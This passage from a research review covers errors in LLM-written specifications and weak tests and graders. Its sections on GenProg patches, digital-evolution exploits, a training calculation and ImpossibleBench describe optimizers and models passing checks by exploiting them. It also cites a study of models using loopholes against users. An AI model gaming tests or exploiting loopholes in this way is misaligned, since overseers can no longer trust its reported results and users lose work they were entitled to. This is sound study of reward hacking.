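For whole projects, the researchers used 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model read the report and the relevant code, then wrote conditions for the functions that the repair had changed. The researchers attached these conditions to the functions and ran the project's tests. The conditions had to hold in every test of the repaired version and fail on the unrepaired version in the tests that exposed the bug.

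| Model | Functions: correct | Functions: complete | Functions: both | Projects: correct | Projects: complete | Projects: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% | 19.6% | 45.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 52.4% | 40.2% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 8.6% |
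| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.9% | 34.7% | 24.3% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 6.8% |

Specifications for single functions were typically too weak, while those for whole projects were more often too strong. The number of tests may explain part of this difference. A project specification had to accept the results of about 123 tests but reject only about three, so it had many more chances to be found too strong than too weak.

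Chen and colleagues attribute the project failures mainly to specifications that were too restrictive or didn't handle the project's dependencies properly. Many of these failures also had little to do with intent. A condition that crashes whenever it runs rejects right results along with wrong ones, even if the model understood the issue.

The models were much better at repairing these issues than at specifying the repair. According to its developer, Claude 4.5 Sonnet repaired 77.2% of them. The comparison is rough because the repair rates come from the companies' own reports and because the tasks differ. A repair has to pass the tests, whereas a specification has to distinguish correct from incorrect behaviour in code that the model didn't write.

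Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, found a similar weakness in 420 Python and Java tasks from 121 open-source projects. They measured completeness by counting how many defective versions of a method violated the generated postconditions. For all five models, the postconditions were much better at accepting correct behaviour than at catching defects, and the gap was wider for complex methods and for methods that depended on the rest of the project.

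### Errors on programming-contest problems

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The models wrote formal specifications for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. They could run the verifier on three sample tests and revise their work, within a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

The final tests included "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to exploit real mistakes in each other's programs. This made them good at exposing specifications that were too weak.

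| Model | Passed all tests of right behaviour | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |

(Agarwal and colleagues use "completeness" for accepting right behaviour and "soundness" for rejecting wrong behaviour, so their "completeness" is what Chen and colleagues call correctness.)

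One problem is to split the whole numbers in a range into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required only that the numbers in a pair not both be even. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the specification accepted the pair 3 and 6.

Another problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification checked that the sticks formed a rectangle but not that the ratio was the smallest. For one list of sticks, it accepted a 9 by 15 rectangle with a ratio of about 17.1, although the list also allowed a square of side 1 with a ratio of 16. The model had written a helper function to compare two ratios but never used it.

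Models also left out facts about the input. In a problem about *n* rectangles, the description states that at least *n* − 1 of them share a point. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted this condition. Without it, the specification also covers inputs that the program was never meant to handle, so nobody could prove that a correct program meets it.

Some specifications were too strong because they described the answer in an unnecessarily complicated way. For one geometry problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the answer as a union of intervals, and its specification rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the same problem with a simpler, column-by-column description.

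Most of these failures don't seem to come from an inability to solve the problem. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to write programs for 187 problems it had specified wrongly, it solved 153. The model was also inconsistent. Over three attempts, it specified 75.6% of the full set of problems correctly at least once, but only 34.8% every time.

The model was also unreliable at checking its own specifications. When Agarwal and colleagues showed it 191 that had failed at least one test, it approved 49. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment also approved many incorrect postconditions, so review by a person or a model can't replace running tests.

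Even a careful set of tests can miss errors. Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 older models to write preconditions and postconditions for 40 tasks adapted from HumanEval, the problem set that Kaufman and Murali also used. The study's handwritten tests exercised every branch of each program. Adding automatically generated tests showed that 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet postconditions that had passed the handwritten tests were wrong.

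All 24 models failed one of the tasks, which was to find the string with the longest "stutter", defined as the same letter at least twice in a row. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of the tests but wrongly counted repeated digits, as in "11", as stutters. Prasetya and colleagues note that a human programmer might make the same mistake.

### Specifications that a verifier accepts

Some earlier studies counted a generated specification as successful if a verifier could prove that the code met it. *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) shows why this is a poor measure. In one example, a Java method swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A language model wrote a postcondition that required only that a lower-case letter become *some* upper-case letter, so turning "a" into "Q" or "A" into anything at all would satisfy it. The precondition was too strict because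 it excluded digits and exclamation marks, which the method handles correctly. The verifier accepted this specification because the code never violates it.

To measure how common this is, Misu and colleagues tested verified specifications on correct outputs and on deliberately altered ones. A specification passed if it accepted at least half of the correct outputs and rejected at least half of the altered ones, a lenient standard. On 120 Java methods, a verifier accepted 86% of the specifications from Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates, but only 2% also passed this test. For SpecGen, which uses language models, the figure fell from 54% to 24%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 50%. On a second set of 662 methods, no model reached 11%.

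A GPT-4o agent that could see these scores and revise its attempts outperformed the best optimised prompts by 5 percentage points on the first set and 12 on the second. Many of its first attempts satisfied the verifier but were too weak, and it strengthened them after seeing which altered outputs they had wrongly accepted.

A low verification rate can be misleading too. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had the best three of ten models from a pilot study write the missing specifications for 303 C functions. The VeriFast verifier accepted only 31.4% of the results, but 92% of the preconditions and postconditions kept the intended behaviour.

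The difference arises because VeriFast needs many statements that only help the proof. One function that adds an item to the end of a list has 34 lines of these statements and 16 lines of program. Fan and colleagues repaired a sample of 50 failed functions by hand and traced 94% of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of verifier. Unlike a postcondition that is too weak, these errors waste time but don't lead to false confidence, because the verifier would reject them.

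### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, an AI system reads a description, writes a formal specification in Lean, and proves that it is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. The system then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference specification. When CLEVER was published in 2025, the best systems completed all four steps for one problem.

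Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *ISOMORPHISM IS NOT ENOUGH*, ran three newer AI agents on all 161 problems. When an agent couldn't prove its specification equivalent to the reference, it had to say whether the reference contained a mistake, its own specification contained a mistake, or the description had two different but defensible readings.

The researchers concluded from the agents' reports that 80 of the 161 human-written references were arguably wrong. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which accepted them all and is correcting the benchmark.

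| Agent's model | Wrote a valid specification in at least one run | Proved a specification equivalent to the reference in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) |

The evidence that Claude's specifications were valid is weaker than the evidence that some references were faulty. A specification counted as valid if Claude judged it a reasonable reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected these judgements, but the CLEVER team didn't review them. The 98.8% also combines three runs. In the last run, Claude could offer up to four specifications for each problem it hadn't yet matched. In single runs, Claude produced valid specifications for 91.3% of the problems with a basic prompt and 97.5% with more guidance.

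Slips in writing Lean caused 48 of the 80 faulty references. The most common was writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". One reference, for a calculation with modulus p, effectively read "p is positive, and the result is right" instead of "if p is positive, the result is right". When p is 0, the first version is false whatever the program returns, so no program can meet the specification. In another 12 references, missing parentheses changed the meaning.

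Other references described the wrong task. One for an encryption function shifted the letters in the direction that decrypts them. Another added the numbers at odd positions when the description asked for the even ones. Claude, by contrast, rarely made notation errors but sometimes left out a condition.

The agents might have seen CLEVER, which was public before their release, in their training data. Sosso and colleagues point out that an agent that had memorised the references would have reproduced their mistakes, not reported them. They also tested GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, on 16 problems. It found seven of the nine faulty references and reported no fault in the other seven problems. The verdicts came from Claude's runs, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 between them identified 77 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper function.

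This is good evidence that current agents can specify short, well-described functions and find mistakes in such specifications that people missed. An earlier check using automatically generated tests had flagged only 18 of the 161 problems. The evidence doesn't show that agents generally write better specifications than people, because the agents could search Lean's libraries and get feedback from its checker, and nobody had audited the human references so closely before.

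The result also comes from easy tasks. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the tests for only 51.1% of the problems. Those problems are harder than the easy tasks, and hidden tests are a stricter check than the agent's own judgment. Time and cost limits may also have mattered. Opus 4.6 passed about two thirds of the tests in each category, which suggests that many of its specifications didn't run at all.

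### Scoring against one reference

An agent that specified a CLEVER problem correctly got no credit if the reference was wrong. By the benchmark's own standard, Claude completed 59 of the 161 problems. When Sosso and colleagues instead let it prove its programs against its own specifications, it completed 151 with a valid specification, out of 157 that were possible. (In the other four, fixed parts of the benchmark made success impossible. Two of these depended on unsolved mathematical conjectures.)

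Correcting the references would not fully solve this. For 13 problems, the reference was sound, but every valid specification Claude wrote was based on a different reading of the description. In one, the reference accepted the output list in any order, while Claude required the original order. When Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to specify every reasonable reading of the problems it hadn't yet matched, it produced 290 specifications for 105 problems. Only 15 of them, covering 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference.

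An equivalence requirement can also accept useless specifications. CLEVER's test requires that any program meeting one specification for every input also meet the other, and vice versa. If both specifications are impossible to satisfy on some input, no program meets either, so the test succeeds even if the two have nothing else in common. Claude proved two such equivalences. Comparing the specifications on each input and output separately would remove this loophole.

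Having the agents write programs for the reference specifications exposed only about half of the faulty ones. Claude could see the flawed specifications and write programs to fit them, and for 34 of the 81 flawed problems its program provably met the specification. This happened more often when the flaw made the specification weaker.

Silva and colleagues checked specifications described as "strong" and found that a benchmark's labels can be as unreliable as its references. A low score on this kind of benchmark may therefore reflect the benchmark's errors as much as the model's.

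### Generated tests

The expected result is the harder part of a test for a language model to write. If the model derives it from the existing code, the test checks that the code does what it already does, even if that is wrong. Suppose a function meant to return the largest number in a list has a bug and returns the smallest. Given 5, 2 and 10, it returns 2. A test that expects 2 will pass now and fail once someone fixes the bug.

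Prasetya and colleagues point out that specifications derived from code have the same weakness. The models in Misu and colleagues' experiments worked from code, and the researchers replaced informative names such as "BinarySearch" with neutral ones so that the models had to rely on the code itself. This fairly tests whether a model can describe code, but a specification written this way will tend to include any bug the code contains.

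Researchers who use models to generate tests often get the expected results from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues asked models only for inputs and took the correct outputs from LeetCode. Agarwal and colleagues used hacks partly because earlier research had found that language models have trouble generating inputs that break an almost correct program.

An early study found that over 62% of the assertions written by four language models were wrong, though that figure is now mainly of historical interest. The closest recent figures are for postconditions. In Chen and colleagues' study, between 12% and 25% of the function specifications from GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected at least one correct result or valid input. The rate was about 18% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder Codeforces problems, including specifications that failed for technical reasons. These recent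 rates aren't directly comparable with the early one, because a whole specification counts as wrong if it contains a single mistake.

Generated checks can be useful even when most of them are imperfect, because rejecting only some of the bad programs can still improve the choice among them. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each LeetCode problem, together with a specification and five test inputs. Only about 13% of its specifications passed all the tests. But choosing the program that best satisfied the specification gave a correct program 73.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% for choosing at random.

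### How quickly the errors are falling

Language models' error rates in specifying short functions have fallen quickly. Prasetya and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Endres and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and another model failed to write a correct postcondition for about 39% of the HumanEval programs. In the CLEVER audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to write a valid specification for 2.5% of problems from the same collection in its guided run. The two studies used different languages and standards, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

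There is less evidence on whole projects. The best result in Chen and colleagues' study, 20.2%, came from a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better. The study didn't measure how fast models were improving, but it suggests that stronger models gain less on projects than on single functions. From the smallest to the largest version of Qwen3 tested, the success rate rose from 0.2% to 25.8% on functions, but only from 0% to 2.0% on projects.

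Slower progress on projects would make sense, because the description of a LeetCode problem contains nearly everything the specification needs, while in a project the relevant facts may be spread over many files. Models will probably get better at finding those facts, but some of them may not be in the files, just as Mars Polar Lander's software requirements omitted the false touchdown signal.

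## Cooperative programmers and optimizers as readers of a specification

Many of the specification errors described so far did no harm, because the programmers did more than the specification required. For example, nobody at Amazon wrote the encryption function that returns a single zero byte for every message, although that function would have passed verification.

An optimizer, meaning any process that searches for whatever scores highest, might well produce the zero byte, which is simpler than encryption and passes the same check. This is the main objection to using the software evidence to predict the results of AI training. That evidence comes mostly from specifications that people read and fixed without saying so, so it may make weak specifications look safer than they are in training.

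### How people fill gaps in what they are told

Listeners regularly infer more than a speaker's words literally mean. Suppose a driver says "I'm low on gas" and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that the reply doesn't logically imply that the station is open. But the reply would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver infers that it is open.

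*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) traced such inferences to a "cooperative principle", by which people expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. They expect a speaker to say as much as necessary and no more, to have evidence for what they say, and to be relevant and clear. Grice thought people have similar expectations in practical work. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, and a cook who needs a spoon doesn't expect a trick one made of rubber.

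Similarly, a programmer asked to put a list in ascending order will assume that the output should contain the same numbers, because the task would be pointless otherwise. Grice's principle also explains why authors leave this condition out, since telling a colleague to keep the numbers would be saying more than necessary. Some omissions are therefore good communication between people and become errors only when an optimizer replaces the programmer.

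People can cooperate in this way without sharing the same final goal. Grice points out that two people can mend a car together even if each hopes to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. But people can only fill gaps using what they know. Mars Polar Lander's programmers had never heard of the false touchdown signal, so they could not have guessed a rule about it, and an omission like that is dangerous no matter who writes the program.

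Some critics think Grice's maxims are too vague to explain many of the inferences people make, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The objection about optimizers depends only on the fact that people make these inferences, not on the details of the theory. The vagueness would be a bigger problem for someone trying to write the maxims into a grader.

### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward in AI training to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars consider this usually impossible, because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for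 $200 leaves out exceptions. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

Such contracts work because law and custom supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase of water later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it might mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A general rule against breaking things would not adequately replace this knowledge, because the vase may not matter if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured patients urgently need.

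On this account, people read contracts cooperatively partly because other people will penalise them if they don't. When the incentives are strong enough, people exploit contracts too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a car repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. A programmer whose pay depended only on passing tests might behave similarly.

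Most programmers have colleagues who read their code and users who complain about it. They can also ask what an unclear requirement means, which an optimizer that only receives a score can't do.

### Program repair that passed the tests

GenProg repairs faulty programs automatically. It changes a program, keeps the versions that pass the most tests, and changes those again until one passes every test. The tests are its whole specification. A 2012 study reported that GenProg repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real programs.

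In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the 414 patches (code changes) behind that result. Only 110 gave the right output for every test input, and only five, covering two bugs, were correct repairs.

The other 304 patches had passed because the test scripts were too weak. For libtiff, a library that handles images, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program reported a normal exit and did not check the image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could pass by making the script crash.

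Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program or making it stop early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. One libtiff patch removed a faulty safety check instead of correcting it, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. To confirm how little these repairs involved, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three bugs, one more than GenProg.

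The libtiff developers had apparently written the weak scripts for their own use. Qi and colleagues conclude that tests good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want it to work, may be too weak for automatic repair. This comes close to testing the objection directly, since the same kind of test suite worked tolerably well for people but failed with an optimizer.

The tests were only part of the problem. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced no patches at all. GenProg may have been unable to construct a correct patch for most of these bugs, or its search may have been too inefficient to find one.

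### Compilers that delete safety checks

A compiler translates a program into machine code and usually optimizes it to run faster. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading data through a null pointer, which points to nothing. If a program performs an undefined operation, the standard allows any result, just as a contract allows any result when its precondition is false. Compilers may therefore assume that programs never perform these operations.

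Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, describe what this did to a piece of the Linux kernel. In simplified form, the code was:

```
socket = tun.socket
if tun is null: return an error
```

The programmer had put the check one line too late. The first line has undefined behavior if `tun` is null, so the compiler gcc treated `tun` as non-null and deleted the check as unnecessary. Normally the first line would have stopped the program if `tun` was null. But an attacker could get around that by making the null address readable, and then only the deleted check would have prevented the attack.

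The researchers built a tool that finds code a compiler could delete for such reasons. Developers confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that it found. The tool also flagged code in 3,471 of the 8,575 C or C++ packages in Debian, a collection of Linux software.

Compilers also came to delete more safety checks over time. Wang and colleagues compiled the same six checks with several versions of gcc. The 2001 version deleted one of them, the 2006 version two, the 2007 version three and the 2013 version five. The researchers call a check a "time bomb" if no existing compiler deletes it but a future one might, and they found 26 in the database program Postgres.

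Compilers are a less direct parallel to AI training than GenProg, because a compiler applies rules that its developers wrote and the standard permits, rather than searching for ways to pass a test. Those developers argue that the faulty programs are to blame, and under the standard they are right. Some versions of gcc also let programmers keep null-pointer checks, though the code then runs more slowly. Still, the history of gcc shows that an error can be harmless for years and become dangerous when the optimizer improves, even if nobody has changed the code containing it.

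### Evolved programs

The empty-list result from the sorting example has occurred in practice. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

This is one of 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or designs with random changes and, in most engineering applications, keeps the ones that score best on a measure called a fitness function. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and it and all the other programs then received perfect scores. Some programs slept forever when the fitness function limited processor use.

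A corrected fitness function can still have another gap. The researcher Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored them by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This produced creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

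Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a fitness function that rewarded low force on the plane and the pilot. Almost immediately, the search found solutions that created a force so large that the simulator's number overflowed and the program recorded zero. The overflow in Ariane 5's software stayed hidden until a faster rocket happened to trigger it, but Feldt's search found this one quickly because overflowing raised the score.

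Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often exploits occur. It also includes successful corrections, such as the GenProg experiments, where the researchers eventually got working programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. They noticed the exploits because the results were absurd, like the empty list. An exploit that resembled good work could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

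### How training can multiply a rare exploit

Whether an exploit matters in training depends on how often the model solves the task honestly. Suppose that a model attempts a task many times before training. A share *p* of its outputs are honest successes, a share *q* are exploits, and the rest fail. The grader gives a reward of 1 to both honest successes and exploits and 0 to failures. Suppose also that training makes every passing output *M* times as likely relative to every failing one. After training, the share of exploits is

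Mq / (Mq + Mp + 1 − p − q)

The table uses q = 0.1%, or one output in a thousand, and M = e¹⁰, which is about 22,000.

| Honest successes before training | Exploits after training | Honest successes after training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 87% | 9% | 4% |

The grader has the same error in every row, but the error hardly matters on the easiest task and ruins the result on the hardest. Training multiplies exploits and honest successes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. On the hardest task, there are ten exploits for every honest success both before and after training. Before training, almost nobody would notice the exploits, because nearly all outputs fail. Training removes the failures and leaves mostly exploits.

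Program repair seems to resemble the bottom row. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied the changes that two later repair systems could make to a program. Among these changes, there was typically at most one correct patch for each bug, and wrong patches that passed all the tests were usually orders of magnitude more common.

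The value of M is an assumption. A factor of this size arises if training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with a weight of 0.1, for departing from the original model. Real training may stop at a much smaller factor. With a factor of 1,000, exploits on the hardest task would end at 48% of outputs. No factor could take them above 91%, their share of the passing outputs at the start.

The calculation also treats each task separately, but a model that learns from easier tasks may get better at the hard one, which would raise p. An exploit learned on hard tasks may also spread to easy ones. And the model has to produce a passing output before training can reinforce it. In 16 attempts at the hardest task, the model has only about a 1.6% chance of producing an exploit and a 0.16% chance of producing an honest success. Training on that task would usually have no passing output to reinforce,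 but the first one to appear would probably be an exploit.

Another simplification is that exploits and honest solutions earn equal rewards. If the grader wrongly marked honest solutions down to 0.8, exploits on the easiest task would end at about 1.5% instead of 0.2%. A grader that is too strict with honest work therefore makes its other gaps more dangerous.

Correcting the grader so that exploits fail would help a lot. Honest successes on the hardest task would then end at about 69%. But this works only if there are at least a few honest successes to begin with, and GenProg may not have had them for most of its bugs.

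### Language models between the two

The best reply to the objection is that language models are very unlike GenProg. A model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it with a grader, so it has already picked up many of the conventions Grice described. If a user asks it to sort a list of numbers, it will almost certainly return the same numbers in order, even if the tests would accept an empty list.

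In the calculation, these conventions lower q. If only one output in a million is an exploit, instead of one in a thousand, exploits end at about 0.7% even on the hardest task. Program repair provides some support for this. Prophet, a later system, used a database of changes by human programmers to learn which patches were likely to be correct. It correctly repaired 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's two, although it could also choose from a better range of patches.

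Language models do fill gaps, but less reliably than the reply suggests. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice and explaining code. They left half of a task's requirements out of each prompt, then checked whether three models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

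The models did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary, at 70.7%. The figure was only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Many of the spacecraft specifications were missing similar conditions, which also mattered only in unusual situations.

The models' guesses were also unstable. Changing the rest of the prompt affected unstated requirements more than twice as much as stated ones, and one update to GPT-4o made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Stating every requirement didn't fully solve the problem, because the models followed each one less reliably as the list grew. These models are now old, and current ones probably do better, since Yang and colleagues found that the more capable models guessed more of the missing requirements.

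A model may understand what someone wants and still not act on it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to comply with the user but keep as many gold rings or other objects as possible. The user then asked for "some", which in ordinary English suggests more than one. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, yet it always answered correctly when asked what the user wanted.

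Other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave more than one object, but Claude was among those that most exploited a different ambiguity, in rules that combined "and" with "or". The experiment gave the models a goal that conflicted with the user's, so they were arguably obeying one instruction at the expense of another. But training with a flawed grader creates a similar conflict between the reward and what the developers meant.

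A model's conventions affect which outputs it produces, but the training step depends only on their scores. If an exploit appears and passes, training reinforces it as strongly as an honest success. Conventions help by making exploits rare at the start (a lower q), but how rare they need to be depends on p. For tasks that a model almost never solves honestly, one exploit in a million outputs could still be too many.

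### What evidence would place them

Giving a model two conflicting specifications can show which one it follows. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written task. Its main instructions were to stop and report faulty tests, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions.

The models, which newer ones have since replaced, behaved very differently depending on the situation. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed these impossible tests 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. On a set of larger software tasks, its rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the task by flagging it for a human. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Some of the difference between programmers and models may therefore come from their working conditions, since a programmer can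 normally ask someone about a test that makes no sense.

Zhong and colleagues also found that letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average rate at which they passed impossible tests from 33% to 38%. This suggests that exploits become more common when honest attempts fail. The calculation used the same q for easy and hard tasks, so it may understate the danger on hard ones.

Such tests measure how a finished model behaves, but the objection is about how training changes it. To test the objection, researchers could take a grader with a known error and count exploits and honest successes on each task before and after training. If the calculation is roughly right, exploits should displace honest successes mainly on tasks where exploits were more common before training. If exploits stay much rarer than predicted, the model's conventions may be affecting more than its initial behavior,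 or the model may be learning honest solutions from other tasks. If exploits also become common on easy tasks, they are probably spreading from the hard ones.

A fair comparison would also need programmers who work under the same conditions as optimizers. Researchers could give them the same weak tests, pay them only for passing, and forbid questions. If many of them also submitted exploits, incentives would explain more of the difference between programmers and optimizers than shared knowledge does.

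## Errors in the tests and graders used to train AI systems

A grader can be too weak and pass bad work, or too strong and fail good work. Programming tasks provide the best evidence of how common each error is, because engineers can read the tests and work out which solutions the tests would accept.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, published in 2023, measures whether a model can repair code, given a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. SWE-bench checks each repair with tests the model doesn't see. Some of them fail before the repair and should pass after it, and the rest check that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

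Many faulty tests remained after this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't mention. In 18.8%, they checked for extra functionality that the description didn't specify, and 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

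One task is to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three. Both sets of tests are too strict for the task as described, although the second set may match what the project's developers wanted.

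The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks in the benchmark. That percentage amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too weak, because weak tests make a model less likely to fail.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a broader audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decisions, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

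In this audit, the engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. By either count, most of the broken tasks were likely to reject good solutions. But people reviewed only the tasks that a filter had flagged, and a filter may miss weak tests more easily than overly strict ones, because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad solution passes.

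OpenAI attributes many of these faults to the tests' original purpose. Developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with each other, and never meant them to judge every possible solution. The libtiff developers' scripts, which GenProg passed easily, had a similar origin.

A model can sometimes pass a task with a faulty test. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but by the engineers' count, only about 75% are either sound or have weak tests. The model must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made good work fail.

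When a test is too strong, a model can still pass by guessing the unstated requirements or remembering them, so the test can reward a model for having seen the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the idea that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. All the models OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for some tasks.

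### Random and consistent errors

The harm a grading error does in training depends largely on whether the model can learn to take advantage of it. Suppose a grader passes a share *a* of bad outputs and fails a share *b* of good ones, at random. Good outputs then earn an average reward of 1 − *b* and bad ones earn *a*, so the difference is

1 − a − b

If a grader passes 10% of bad work (*a*) and fails 20% of good work (*b*), good work passes 80% of the time and bad work 10%, a difference of 0.7. Good work still earns more on average, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, although it needs more attempts. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, good and bad work earn the same on average, so the model can't learn from the reward which is better. If they add up to more than 1, bad work earns more than good work.

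Consistent errors don't average out. If a grader always passes one kind of bad output, that kind gets the same reward as a good output, however rare it is at first. The table applies the earlier calculation of how training multiplies exploits to a task where 1% of a model's outputs are good before training.

| Grading error | Bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| Passes 1% of bad outputs at random | 0.5% |
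| Passes 20% of bad outputs at random | 3% |
| Always passes one kind, which makes up 1% of bad outputs | 50% |

The first and third graders have the same error rate before training, so measuring that rate would not show which one is dangerous.

The calculation assumes that training averages over a very large number of attempts. At the start, about 95% of the attempts that the second grader passes would be bad. A short training run could easily reinforce the bad ones by chance, so random errors are tolerable only if the model gets enough attempts.

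Some consistent errors do little harm. A program that grades mathematics by comparing text might reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". The model can learn to write fractions without getting worse at mathematics. If the program instead accepts any response that contains the right number, the model can exploit this by learning to list many numbers. If the reference answer is wrong, the model can pass only by giving that wrong answer. It can learn to do this for a single problem, but what it learns is unlikely to help it with others.

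A test suite normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, so most of its errors are consistent. The most dangerous errors are probably those that recur across many tasks. If a model can edit the test files in every project, it can learn one exploit that works in all of them, whereas exploiting a missing test for one function teaches it little that applies to other projects.

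### Re:Form and the reward for verification

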